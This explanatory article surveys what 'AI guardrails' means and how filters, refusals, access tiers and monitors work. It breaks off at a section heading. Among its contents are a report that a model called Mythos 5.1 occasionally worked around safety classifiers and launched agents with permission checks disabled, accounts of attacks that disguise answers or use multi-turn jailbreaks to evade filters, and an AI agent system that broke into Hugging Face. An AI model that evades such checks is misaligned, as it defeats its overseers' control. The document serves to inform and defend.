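# What "AI guardrails" means: technical limits, access tiers, human control, and voluntary and binding rules

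## What do people mean by "AI guardrails"?

An AI guardrail is a limit placed on an AI system or on how people use it. Governments and companies use the word for software filters, restrictions on who may use a system, human supervision, contract clauses and laws, and they often don't say which they mean.

President Donald Trump used the word "guardrail" in very different ways within a few months of 2026. On 15 May, on the flight back from a summit in Beijing, he told reporters that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Asked whether that meant biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he said "Could be." On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president,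 according to Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. On 24 September, the morning of another summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He meant the US Department of Justice, as Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) explained.

It is not obvious which guardrails Trump meant in May. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed 'Standard' AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* objected that no standard guardrails exist, since the US government's general framework for AI risk is voluntary and China's are optional too. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been more specific a day earlier. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported him saying that the two delegations would set up a protocol to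 keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Such a protocol limits who can get a technology, whereas the Department of Justice mostly acts after someone has broken a law. The September post did not settle what the administration wanted either. In the same week, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

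### From roads to software

Dictionary.com dates the word *guardrail* to 1825–35. It can mean a railing beside a staircase or a road or, on British railways, a short extra rail fitted inside the main one to help keep a train's wheels on the track. A roadside barrier matters only once a driver has lost control, while the railway kind guides a train that is running normally. People who talk about AI guardrails are nearly always thinking of the roadside barrier, though some of what they describe works more like the extra rail.

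American political writers used the metaphor well before AI companies did. Anderson, in *Guardrails*, cites "No Guardrails", a March 1993 *Wall Street Journal* editorial in which Daniel Henninger mourned the loss of a more settled and restrained public life. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt later called norms the "soft guardrails of democracy" and contrasted them with the "hard guardrails" of the constitution, in a passage quoted in LitCharts' guide to *How Democracies Die*. AI policy has the same division between limits that companies promise to follow and limits that courts can enforce.

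Software managers gave the word a slightly different meaning. API Evangelist, a site about the interfaces through which programs exchange data, contrasts guardrails with gates. At a gate, work stops until a review board approves it. A guardrail lets teams work quickly and stops them only from making disastrous mistakes. The comparison appeals to politicians who want to encourage an industry, presumably because it suggests a limit that careful companies will hardly notice. But some of the limits now in force are gates. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI said only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, during a testing period.

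Toolmakers have since used the word in product names. The consultancy McKinsey lists several of these products in its introduction to the subject, including NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia for adding limits to applications that use language models. McKinsey uses the highway comparison to warn that AI guardrails do not guarantee safety, just as road barriers do not prevent all injuries.

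People who build these systems disagree about whether the comparison helps. *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) gives both sides of a debate among staff at dxw, a British digital agency. Those who wanted to drop the word pointed out that a steel barrier is tangible and fairly predictable, and that people can usually see where it has failed. An AI "guardrail" may be only a written instruction to the model, or a second model that checks the first, and nobody knows exactly how often either will fail. Their colleagues replied that steel barriers also corrode, that people climb over them, and that the word is already established.

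McKinsey describes most guardrails as fully deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result, while dxw describes them as often non-deterministic. They are probably describing different kinds of guardrail. A list of banned words always gives the same result for the same sentence, whereas a language model may follow a written instruction one time and not the next. But the list will also always miss harmful sentences that don't contain the listed words. The stronger argument against the guardrail metaphor is therefore that failure rates are unknown, which applies to both kinds.

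### Models, services and the companies behind them

A model is the trained program that turns a request into an answer. People use it through a deployed service, which includes the model and the software, filters, accounts and terms of use around it. Two services can run on the same model and behave differently because their operators have put different limits around it.

The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users, often inside its own product. One company may do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but the work is often split. In Singapore, for example, the government's technology agency runs a platform through which other agencies use commercial language models with the government's own filters already in place, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. When one of those agencies offers the public a chatbot, a commercial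 developer has trained the model, the technology agency has added filters, and the agency itself has decided what the chatbot is for. Any of the three may have set limits, and any of them may have caused a failure.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without the developer's filters and account checks. The model keeps the habits it learned in training, but a skilled user can train those away. Open models also have legitimate uses that closed services sometimes block. Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against a cyberattack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team turned to an open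 model from China instead, as Roytburg reported.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Limits matter more for agents because their actions can do direct damage, whereas a person can disregard a bad answer. In one example from dxw, an AI deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on. For agents, limiting permissions (which files the system may open, which commands it may run) can matter more than limiting what the system writes.

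A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. One example in the spring of 2026 was Mythos, which its developer, Anthropic, judged too dangerous for wide release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Much of what governments call guardrails concerns frontier models, while most guardrail products on sale are for ordinary business chatbots.

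### Five senses of the word

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reserves "guardrails" for software that is separate from the model, or "separate components from the LLM itself" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind most chatbots). One component checks the user's request before the model receives it, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. The agency's example is a chatbot that explains healthcare financing to the public and must not give medical advice. GovTech has built a product along these lines called Sentinel. On its *Sentinel* page, it describes the product as a "Guardrails as a Service" platform for use across the government, though in May 2025 it still labelled it a proof of concept. The risks GovTech lists for Sentinel include abusive language, leaks of personal data and prompt injection (text written to override the system's instructions).

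GovTech's definition is narrow because it leaves out refusals that the developer has trained into the model, although the agency acknowledges that models have them. In the wider sense, a technical guardrail is any limit built into an AI service, whether a trained refusal, a filter, or a restriction on what an agent may access.

Access restrictions limit who can use a model without changing the model itself. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned of the risks to children from AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners, where "safety guardrails" are missing. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said of the services her office had examined that "none of these four AI companions had any meaningful age checks in place". Age checks are among the simplest access restrictions. More elaborate schemes sort users into access tiers, each open only to people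 who meet set conditions. In February 2026 OpenAI announced such a scheme for security specialists, which *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as "trusted access" on top of "baseline safeguards for all users". By April, users approved for the highest tier could get a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In a tier of this kind, the company checks users more closely so that it can check their requests less.

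Human control is the vaguest of the five. Xi Jinping said in September 2026 that AI development should be "always under human control", a phrase that doesn't specify which humans or how much control. Companies can be nearly as vague. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), about supplying its models to the US military for classified work, lists among its protections that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop". A person in the loop might approve each action, watch and step in when something looks wrong, or review the records afterward. OpenAI describes its engineers helping the government and its safety researchers improving the systems over time, which is much less control than having a person approve each use.

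The same document gives the clearest example of guardrails as contract terms. OpenAI wrote that its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". One clause bars the department from deliberately using the system to spy on Americans at home. Such a clause makes the spying a breach of contract but does not technically prevent it. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. A few paragraphs earlier, the company used the word in its technical sense when it assured readers that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models. Most customers never negotiate their own contract and instead accept a usage policy, the developer's general terms on what customers may and may not do with its model.

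In the last sense, a guardrail is a rule that a company promises to follow or a legislature imposes by law. When California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, his office presented it as "commonsense guardrails" on the development of frontier models. The law requires large developers to publish a framework showing how they have taken account of recognised standards and good practice, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from those that do not comply, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It is therefore a binding rule, meaning one that an authority or a court can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. Voluntary commitments can later become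 binding. Several California developers had already designed their own safety tests and security protections, and a release from the California Senate described the bill as one that "codifies these voluntary commitments".

A "voluntary" rule imposes no legal duty, but companies can still face heavy pressure to comply. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release and described developers' participation as voluntary. That same month, O'Brien reported, the Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model for two weeks, and OpenAI restricted its own new model at the administration's request.

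Companies also use the word for their internal policies. McKinsey defines guardrails in terms of a company's "organizational standards, policies, and values", so a filter that keeps a chatbot's tone in line with the brand counts as one. Techopedia's *What is an AI Guardrail?* counts written guidelines themselves as guardrails, for example on how staff collect and store training data, alongside technical controls and laws. An internal policy is the weakest kind of rule, because management can rewrite it without telling anyone outside, and a company that hasn't published its policy has made no public promise to follow it.

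The senses overlap in practice because one kind of limit is often used to carry out another. Australia's codes on age-restricted material are binding, and Inman Grant said in a release carried by Medianet (2026) that a companion chatbot can comply either by preventing the service from generating sexually explicit material or by checking users' ages. The same legal rule can therefore lead one company to adopt a technical limit and another to restrict access. A company that defies a direction to comply faces civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

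### Three questions to ask

When a company or a government announces guardrails, three questions bring out what it has announced.

1. What is limited? It might be the text a model produces, the people who may use it, the actions an agent may take, the purposes a customer may pursue, or the conduct of the developer itself.
2. Who sets the limit, and who can change it? GovTech advises teams to log content that a filter scores as low-risk, warn the user at a middling score and block at a high one, and it leaves the teams free to move those thresholds. A product manager can therefore loosen such a guardrail in an afternoon. Loosening a statute takes a vote of the legislature.
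3. What happens when it fails? Harmful material may get through, or, as Delangue's team found, the limit may stop people with good reasons. It also matters whether anyone will notice, and whether the person harmed can do anything about it.

Trump's phrase "standard guardrails" leaves all three questions unanswered. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" is more informative. Here the limit applies to conduct that is already illegal. Congress writes the statutes, and officials who answer to the president decide which cases to bring. If the guardrail fails, a prosecution or lawsuit will likely follow the harm, but there may be no consequence for harmful conduct that no statute forbids. If the guardrail is a strong and smart president, the same person can both set and lift the limit.

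### A customer-service chatbot

The Dutch bank ING built a customer-support chatbot with guardrails that filter out sensitive information and risky advice, according to McKinsey. McKinsey does not say who at the bank can adjust the filters, or what happens to a customer who acts on bad advice that gets past them.

The gaps are easier to see in a simpler, invented case. An online furniture shop downloads an open-weight model under a licence that puts no conditions on its use, and runs it as a chatbot on its website. The shop adds a filter that blocks abusive language and removes personal data, and tells visitors that the chatbot "has guardrails". Anyone can use the chatbot, and no employee reads the conversations. The shop has published no promises about its use of AI, and it trades in a place with no law on chatbots.

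| Sense | What it would limit | Who could change it | What would follow a failure | Does the shop have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Abuse and personal data in questions and answers | The shop's web team | A bad answer gets out, or the filter blocks a harmless question | Yes |
| Access | Who may chat, for example only customers who have logged in | The shop | People the shop meant to keep out use the chatbot | No |
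| Human control | What the chatbot may do without an employee's approval | The shop's managers | An employee misses the error, or sees it too late | No |
| Contract | What the shop may use the model for | The developer and the shop, by agreement | The developer ends the contract | No |
| Rules | What the shop owes its customers when it uses AI | The shop, for a promise; a legislature, for a law | Complaints over a broken promise; a penalty for a broken law | No |

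The claim on the website is true in the technical sense of "guardrails". Suppose the chatbot tells a customer she has sixty days to return a sofa, when the shop allows thirty. The answer is polite and contains no personal data, so the filter lets it through, as its makers intended, and no employee sees it. None of the shop's guardrails gives the customer a remedy, though she may have one under ordinary consumer law, as she would if a salesman had misinformed her.

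The gap widens if the shop later turns the chatbot into an agent that can issue refunds. The filter hasn't changed and the sentence on the website is still true, but if the agent gets the returns policy wrong, it now pays out money before anyone at the shop knows about the mistake.

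## How do the technical guardrails in an AI service work, and how well?

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its downloaded model with one it rents from a developer over the internet, but keeps the agent that can issue refunds. A visitor asks the chatbot to refund somebody else's order and confirm the delivery address. A typical service has six points where a guardrail could act on this request, and different companies control them.

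### One request, step by step

The shop's software can check the message before the model receives it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage pre-processing. The paper surveys and tests guardrails against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its limits. The check may be a list of banned words, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed) or another language model that infers what the user wants. Stopping a request here usually takes little computing power, because the main model doesn't run. The visitor's message is polite and mentions no forbidden subject, so it passes the check.

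The model then receives her message together with the system prompt, which is text she cannot see. The developer may put standing instructions there, and the shop adds its own, for example to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version of the Mythos model, handled harmful requests in tests on Anthropic's own chat site. But a model reads both instructions and messages as text, which makes prompt injection possible.

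The next guardrail is the developer's training of the model to refuse some requests. These refusals cannot be inspected as a separate component, and they vary between versions. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Trained refusal is a weak defence against the shop's visitor. The model may have been trained to be careful with home addresses, but it cannot determine whose order this is unless the shop's software provides that information.

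A filter can also check the answer before the visitor sees it. The shop's filter removes personal data, so it would strip out the address. Checking answers takes longer than checking requests, since the filter usually has to wait for the model to finish. A harmful answer can also look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier filters by having the model disguise its answers. The company's newer classifier reads the answer alongside the request and keeps checking while the model writes.

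The refund is an action, and the shop can check it with ordinary code. Before any money moves, the payment system compares the account that placed the order with the account making the request, and declines the refund if they differ, however persuasive the message was. For larger sums, the shop might also make the agent wait for an employee's approval.

The last guardrail is logging, which doesn't block a request but lets the shop notice that the same visitor has tried forty order numbers. Logs can also reveal misbehaviour by the model. When monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched further agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal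 of its own. Still, a permission check protects the shop only if it runs somewhere the agent cannot alter it.

Some developers use monitoring to interrupt a model's work as well as record it. OpenAI lists three kinds of protection for its GPT-6 Astra model: training to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests, additional protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised.

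| Step | Who controls it in a hosted service | What remains after someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the request | Deployer, developer or both | Nothing |
| Instructions in the system prompt | Developer and deployer | Nothing; the new operator writes their own |
| Trained refusal | Developer | The refusals, until someone removes them |
| Check on the answer | Deployer, developer or both | Nothing |
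| Permission check on actions | Whoever runs the agent | Only what the new operator builds |
| Logs and later review | Deployer and developer | Nothing the developer can see |

Trained refusal is the only step included in a model's weights, and people publish copies of open models with it removed, called "abliterated" models. Alibaba, for its open filter model *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), and the games platform Roblox, for its own filter, both used abliterated models to write some of the example answers for training. A responsible operator can rebuild the missing steps around a downloaded model, as the furniture shop partly did in the earlier example, but the developer has no technical means of making an irresponsible operator do so.

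### From a written policy to a score

Somebody has to write down what counts as harmful before a filter can look for it, and two services can rightly define it differently. Roblox's policy has 25 categories of violation, including child exploitation and terrorism, but also asking for donations and directing users to other sites, which a general-purpose filter would be unlikely to look for. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), who built Roblox's filter, point out in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that content about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but inappropriate in one for under-18s.

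Developers then have to turn the policy into examples. Roblox's team gave the policy text to a language model, which wrote requests designed to lead a chatbot into breaking each rule. Other models answered the requests, and further models judged the answers. To test the finished filter, policy experts labelled 2,872 exchanges by hand. Three experts reviewed each exchange, and a label counted only if two of them agreed. The test set had 124 examples about illegal or regulated goods but only one about intellectual property, which is too few to show how well the filter spots copyright problems.

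Some deployers use a list of risks that comes with the filter. *YuFeng-XGuard*, for example, covers nine broad areas of risk, split into 28 categories taken from an existing safety benchmark. An operator can add, widen or narrow a category by describing the change in words, without retraining the filter.

A classifier trained on the examples usually gives a score, not just a yes or no. The operator picks a threshold, and the service blocks anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones that resemble them. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

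Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms, Claude Mythos for vetted organisations and Claude Fable for everyone. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives those safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to all users. When one of Fable's filters flags a request, the service usually passes it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. When Fable 5 launched, its filter caught almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. It launched with the broad filter anyway because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

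Harmful biology requests are hard to separate from harmless ones because the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to hurt them. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the filter's rules to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts, produced training examples from the new rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85%. Most questions about lab results or school biology should now go through. The filter still catches requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, plus a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. Researchers who need those subjects have to apply for verified access.

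Fable 5.1's cybersecurity guardrails let anyone search for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but block the same search in compiled programs, the form computers run. Attackers are more likely to work from compiled programs, though Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to do so too.

### A million requests a day

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so each day it stops 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

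The filter stops 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, which is 9,990. So it blocks 10,940 requests in all, and only about 9% of them are harmful.

The proportion is so low because harmful requests are rare. If only 100 of the million were harmful, the same filter would stop 95 of them along with 9,999 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful. This is a particular problem for the most serious dangers, since very few people ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon.

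Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the problem. This filter is about 99.0% accurate, but a filter that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Now the service adds a second filter with the same error rates and blocks any request that either one flags. If the filters' errors are independent, the new filter catches 95% of the 50 harmful requests that the old one missed, so on average 2.5 a day get through. But it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 989,010 legitimate requests that the old filter passed, which adds about 9,890 wrongful blocks, for a total of about 19,880. The service could instead block only requests that both filters flag, which would nearly eliminate wrongful blocks but let more harmful requests through.

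| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent filters, either can block | 2.5 | about 19,880 | 5% |
| Two independent filters, both must object | 97.5 | about 100 | 90% |

Real filters are not independent. Companies often train them on similar examples, under the same policy, starting from similar models, so a disguise that gets a request past one filter may also get it past another. If the second filter made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the service would still miss 50 harmful requests and wrongly block 9,990 legitimate ones. Most real pairs probably perform somewhere between that case and the results in the table.

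Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between filters on about 7,000 exchanges from people who were trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. They compared filters that are separate language models reading the conversation with probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The scores of two language-model filters were more closely correlated than those of a language-model filter and a probe. Combining two language-model filters helped only modestly, but adding a probe to one of them helped much more, apparently because the probe picks up different signals.

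Anthropic now uses a probe and a language-model filter together. In the version the paper describes, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the language-model filter, and the decision is based on a weighted average of their two scores. A flag from the probe only triggers a closer look, so its threshold can be low without annoying many users. Because the language-model filter, which needs more computing power, seldom runs, Anthropic says the extra computing is only about 1%. A shop that rents its model cannot build a probe, because it sees only the text that goes in and comes out.

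### What independent tests found

The filters that academic researchers have tested do much worse than the invented one. Wang and colleagues first sorted guardrails along six dimensions:

- the stage at which the check happens;
- the technique, from fixed rules to a full language model;
- how much text the guardrail considers at once, from single words to a whole conversation;
- whether it alters a suspicious request or only inspects it;
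- whether it works without access to the model's internals;
- whether it gives reasons for its verdict.

They then tested thirteen set-ups against nine kinds of attack and scored them on security (how many attacks succeeded), efficiency (how much delay and memory the guardrail added) and usefulness (how many harmless requests it flagged).

With no guardrail, an average of 23.7% of attacks drew a harmful answer from the main test model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best guardrail, a version of GuardReasoner that reasons through each request before it reaches the model, lowered that to 13.5%. SmoothLLM, which scrambles some of the characters in a request to disrupt attacks, raised the rate to 30.3%. One attack that took place over several turns of conversation and adapted as it went succeeded 91% of the time against the model with no guardrail, and over 90% of the time against most of the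 guardrails.

The stricter guardrails also hindered ordinary users. One version of a guardrail called SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts that other researchers had written to sound alarming. On everyday prompts, the worst rate was 8.3%. GuardReasoner caused long delays and used a lot of memory, and no guardrail was best on every measure.

Sometimes the model prevented harmful answers without any help from the guardrail. Prompt Guard, a small filter from Meta, missed all 315 harmful requests in Bengali, yet only 4.4% of them led to a harmful answer, the same rate as with no guardrail. Judged by that figure alone, the filter would have seemed to work well.

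These tests used small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about services running today. The trade-off between security and usefulness is more likely to still apply, because any threshold creates it.

A newer benchmark, GuardZoo, tests whether filters recognise harm. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. It contains 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets and covers 15 categories of harm, including agents that break their operator's rules. Three commercial language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, labelled every conversation. Where all three agreed on whether a conversation was unsafe and in what way, their label stood. They disagreed on 12,327 conversations, or 38%, and human annotators settled those. This disagreement suggests that some apparent filter errors reflect disputes over what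 should count as harmful.

Nine off-the-shelf filters from Meta, Alibaba and Google correctly classified between 45% and 77% of the conversations as safe or unsafe, while random guessing would get 50%. After further training on GuardZoo's examples, filters from the same three families reached 87% to 89%, so some of the earlier errors probably occurred because the filters had learned definitions of harm that differed from GuardZoo's.

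The improvement did not carry over well to new material. The researchers had kept two of the nine sources out of the training, and they used these to test four of the retrained filters. They measured the results with the F1 score, which is high only if a filter finds most of the harm and is usually right when it raises an alarm. For unsafe conversations, the F1 score fell from about 90 out of 100 to between 37 and 66. Mo and colleagues also built a system that sends each conversation to specialised filters. It was better at naming the type of harm, but its F1 score for unsafe conversations on the unfamiliar sources was hardly higher than that of the best single filter.

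### What developers report

Developers can test the systems they run with real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe how testers tried to get eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An answer counted as a success if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness, a method that worked on more than five of the eight questions. No method worked on all eight. In December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests in Anthropic's live traffic.

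At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500, against 10,940 for the invented filter. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be anything up to that. One weakness in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate, because a weakness here means a method that works repeatedly, and a single harmful answer would not have counted. The closest figure to a miss rate in the paper comes from a test of the probe alone on recorded attacks, about 1.4% of which still succeeded. People inventing new attacks would presumably succeed more often. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that worked on most of the questions against a slightly earlier version of the filters, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

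Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two disguises evaded Anthropic's older filters, but one cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. Given the gap between those two results, Cunningham and colleagues still thought attackers could probably find disguises that weaken the model even less.

Figures for wrongful refusals depend heavily on who is asking. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a statement from Anthropic that its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. These figures can all be right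 because most people never ask about biology, so a filter that stops nearly every biology question hardly affects the average even though biologists run into it constantly.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. To improve on both, the model has to get better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, because moving the refusal threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

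None of these figures measures how much harm gets through in ordinary use. A harmful request that a filter misses looks like any other request in the logs until somebody reviews it.

### What no filter can guarantee

For some rules, better engineering will never remove all of a filter's errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) presents a theorem that identifies which rules a filter can enforce perfectly.

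In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that examines a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, since a guard can block everything or pass everything. The theorem is that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given output breaks the policy.

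An algorithm that decides whether any given text is forbidden can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, someone with an exact guard can decide whether a text is forbidden by running the model on one prompt after another, with every possible set of random choices, until it produces that text. This must happen eventually, because the model can produce any text. The guard's output for that prompt and text then gives the answer. So if no algorithm can decide the policy, no exact guard for it exists. Any guard for such a policy must also make infinitely many mistakes, because a finite number could be corrected with a list of exceptions, which would make the guard exact.

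A program can enforce a ban on certain phrases by reading each output from start to finish, but no program can always determine whether another program would delete a file when run. For any calculation, someone can write a program that carries it out and then deletes a file. That program deletes the file only if the calculation finishes. A guard that could identify exactly which programs delete files could therefore determine whether any given calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

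The theorem doesn't determine how often a guard will be wrong in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The guard uses a finite list of outputs that covers nearly everything the model is likely to produce. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. But no general method can produce these lists for the undecidable policies. Real services also limit the length of their answers, so the number of possible outputs is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

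A low average error is also less reassuring when attackers choose the requests. Amer and colleagues express this as a formula. Suppose attackers account for a share α of all uses, get a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and cause at least λ in damage each time they succeed. The average damage per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however well the guard handles other requests. In the invented service, α is 0.001 and σ is 0.05, which gives at least 50λ for every million requests. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

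This favours checking what an agent does over checking what it writes. A monitor that sees every action and can stop any of them can exactly enforce a definite list of forbidden actions. An operating system can refuse to delete a file, even though no filter can recognise every file-deleting program by reading it. The furniture shop's refund check works the same way, but it enforces only the rule as written. If the shop forbids automatic refunds above 500 euros, the agent can still pay out 499 by mistake.

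Amer and colleagues advise against rules that forbid a system from ever producing text with a certain meaning or effect. They say a rule should instead state a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker for which it holds.

### The charge of managing appearances

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a company whose safety strategy begins and ends with guardrails "may just be managing appearances". All three work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI risk management, so they have an interest in companies buying more than filters. They say legal trouble usually comes from context. For example, plausible but wrong medical guidance, or a decision that discriminates against a protected group, need not contain any banned words.

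They describe guardrails mostly as quick filters for words and topics that need little computing power, which understates what the classifiers that large developers now run can do. But the objection applies to better classifiers too, because they still detect only the categories in their policies. A filter trained to detect weapons advice would let through the chatbot's mistake about returning a sofa, just as a list of swear words would.

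Defenders of guardrails usually argue that imperfect layers still reduce harm. The evidence supports this well when the layers look for the same harm in different ways. The best guardrail in Wang and colleagues' tests cut successful attacks by about two-fifths, on top of what the model already refused. Anthropic's probe caught attacks that its other filters missed. Logs also help, because an attacker who succeeds on the 14th attempt leaves a record of 13 failures that someone could notice.

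More layers of the same kind would not have caught the wrong answer about the sofa, because none of them compares answers with the shop's returns policy. Burt and colleagues want companies to ask which risks their guardrails don't cover, and to test how a system behaves with people who use it as intended. They argue that tests by would-be attackers miss most of the risks in ordinary use. The furniture shop, for example, could ask its chatbot a few hundred everyday questions about returns and check the answers against the policy.

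## How do developers decide who gets access to which model?

Some requests are dangerous or useful depending on who sends them. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The engineer wants the code to prove that the flaw is real and to check that the repair works. A filter that reads only the text has to treat the two requests alike, and retraining it won't help much, because the text doesn't show who is asking. Developers have therefore started to check users as well, and they lift some limits for those who pass.

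### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. The attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as a system of autonomous AI agents, which left a log of more than 17,000 events.

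The company's staff wanted to use AI to read that log, reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' filters blocked the requests, which contained large quantities of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials within the company's systems.

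This was the attack behind Delangue's speech to the UN Security Council. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reported that he called the danger "asymmetry", because usage policies restrict defenders while attackers ignore them. According to Roytburg, he also told the council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue is not a neutral source, and the company did not name the models that refused. But the account is plausible, since a filter that looks for attack code will probably react to a log full of it. In its written disclosure, which is milder than the speech, Hugging Face called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

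By then, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran programmes for vetted defenders. With approval, the log might have passed the filters, but Hugging Face would have had to apply in advance, and the credentials would still have gone to an outside company.

### Five steps of access

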